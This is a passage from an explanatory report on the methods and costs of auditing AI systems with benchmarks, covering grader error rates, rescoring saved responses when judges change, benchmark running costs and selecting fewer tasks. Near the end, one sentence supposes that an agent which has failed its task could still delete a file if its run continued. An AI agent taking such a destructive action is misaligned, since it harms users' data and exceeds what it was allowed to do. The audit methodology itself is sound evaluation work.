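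The same could happen in the audit of the update. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the old version's acceptable replies but 1% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style. If the auditor uses the old version's error rates to correct both totals, the estimated failure rate is correct for the old version, at 2.0%, but is 2.05% for the new version, whose true rate is 1.5%. The audit would then show a slight deterioration when the system had improved. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model, which means paying for new labels when the system changes.

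### Rescoring old responses

When the grader changes, the auditor needs the old model's responses as well as its scores. Suppose the old model scored 50% under the old grader and the new model scores 60% under the new grader. If the new grader gives the old model's saved responses 54%, only 6 points of the 10-point gain come from the change of model.

Scale, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, has a benchmark called MultiChallenge that tests how well models follow instructions and remember information over a long conversation. For each conversation, people write a yes-or-no question that an AI judge answers to decide whether the model's final reply passes. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 Scale replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 tasks. Agreement between the judge and people rose by more than 5 percentage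 points.

This probably made the benchmark more accurate, but better agreement does not show whether scores rose or fell. Scale reran the latest models, but Gupta and Siegel give no before-and-after scores and do not say whether Scale rescored older models' replies. They report progress between generations of models, such as a near doubling of Gemini's score. If the older scores came from the old judge, some of that progress could be due to the new judge or the revised tasks.

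Rescoring the old replies would separate these effects where only the judge or its question changed. If Scale also changed the conversation, only rerunning the old model would help, because the old reply answers a different prompt.

Rescoring can introduce new errors, especially for agents, because the grader may have to replay their actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. New criteria for its airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, in both directions, and reversed the order of two models. In another part of the test, the rescoring software failed to recognise how four files had been recorded, and it rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the software still reported them as ordinary results.

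An auditor can catch such faults by first rescoring the saved responses with the old grader. If this does not reproduce the old scores, something other than the grader has changed. Liu also recommends recording the grader's version with every score and publishing the change for each task.

### Building, rerunning, refreshing and storing

The cheapest design depends on which of these activities costs the most. Building a test set mostly takes expert time. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert questions published in 2025, offered contributors $500,000 in prizes, or about $200 per question before the cost of review. At an assumed $20 per judgement, the roughly 5,100 screening judgements behind SWE-bench Verified would cost about $100,000, or $200 for each task in the final set.

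Setting up the software also takes time. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person a week. Their shared system, HAL, reduced this to hours. They then used it to make 21,730 attempts at tasks, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt.

Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used HAL's data to compare the cost of testing one agent once on each benchmark.

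| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (research with web search) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Some of these figures are too high. Liu found that HAL had counted the cost of model calls twice in 70 of 134 runs, and HAL's maintainers confirmed the error. In the runs Liu could check, reported costs were on average 36.5% above the real ones. Liu does not say whether the $40,000 total contains the same error. If it is also 36.5% too high, the real total was about $29,000.

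A cheap run may include too few tasks to answer the auditor's question. If two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, a paired comparison with 50 tasks needs a difference of about 18 percentage points to reach 80% power.

The cost of rerunning a test also changes over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimate for coding is very uncertain because it draws on only 21 prices. Developers rarely changed the prices of existing proprietary models, so rerunning an old one will probably cost an auditor about the same as before, but running the newest model on the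 same cases may cost far more.

Refreshing a test set means paying for new cases, runs of both the old and the new system on them, and human labels to check the grader. If writing and checking a case costs $10, the second wave's new cases would cost $108,000 for a fresh sample, $39,000 if half are carried over, and nothing for a rerun. Cases from a log need no writing, but people may still have to label the responses. If each label costs $5, labelling both fresh samples in full would cost $108,000, while 2,000 labels to correct an AI grader would cost $10,000. Some tests need further human work, such as timing how long people take on the tasks, and METR lacks these timings for most of its long tasks.

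Storage is cheap by comparison. HAL's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which take up roughly 10 gigabytes and cost less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Copies of software environments take more space, and personal data needs security and legal work. But cost is no reason to delete the responses when test logs contain no personal data.

### Testing with fewer questions

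Auditors can also save money by leaving out the least informative tasks. Tasks that every agent passes, or every agent fails, don't help rank the agents. Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and still ranked agents in nearly the same order. Random selection was less reliable, and keeping only the hardest tasks gave much worse rankings.

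The smaller sets were worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. When Ndzomga tested agents with a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks, even the best selection methods explained on average only 65% of the variation in scores. They still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Most of the mistakes probably involve agents with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer or auditor wants to compare. Similar scores can be hard to separate even with a full benchmark. Kotawala found that 12,032 questions were too few to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on one leaderboard.

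The rule also relies on accurate past results. On TAU-bench Airline, Liu found that HAL had graded only about half of one agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the missing attempts raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap with its rival. Ndzomga used HAL's results for this benchmark, so some tasks may have looked harder than they were.

A sudden improvement in models can saturate the selected tasks, so Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full set to check for this. The first 5 to 10 agents also have to take the full test before there is enough data to choose tasks. On one benchmark, only 4 of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

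Evaluators can also save money by stopping an agent's run once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a coding benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model tested. It reports that stopping early brings substantial savings with little effect on success rates or rankings. Safety auditors have to be more careful, because an agent that has clearly failed its task could still delete a file if the run continued.

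Keeping only mid-difficulty tasks would be useless for the audit of the update. A typical case in that audit fails about 2% of the time, so the rule would discard nearly all the cases, including those where a new failure would be most alarming.
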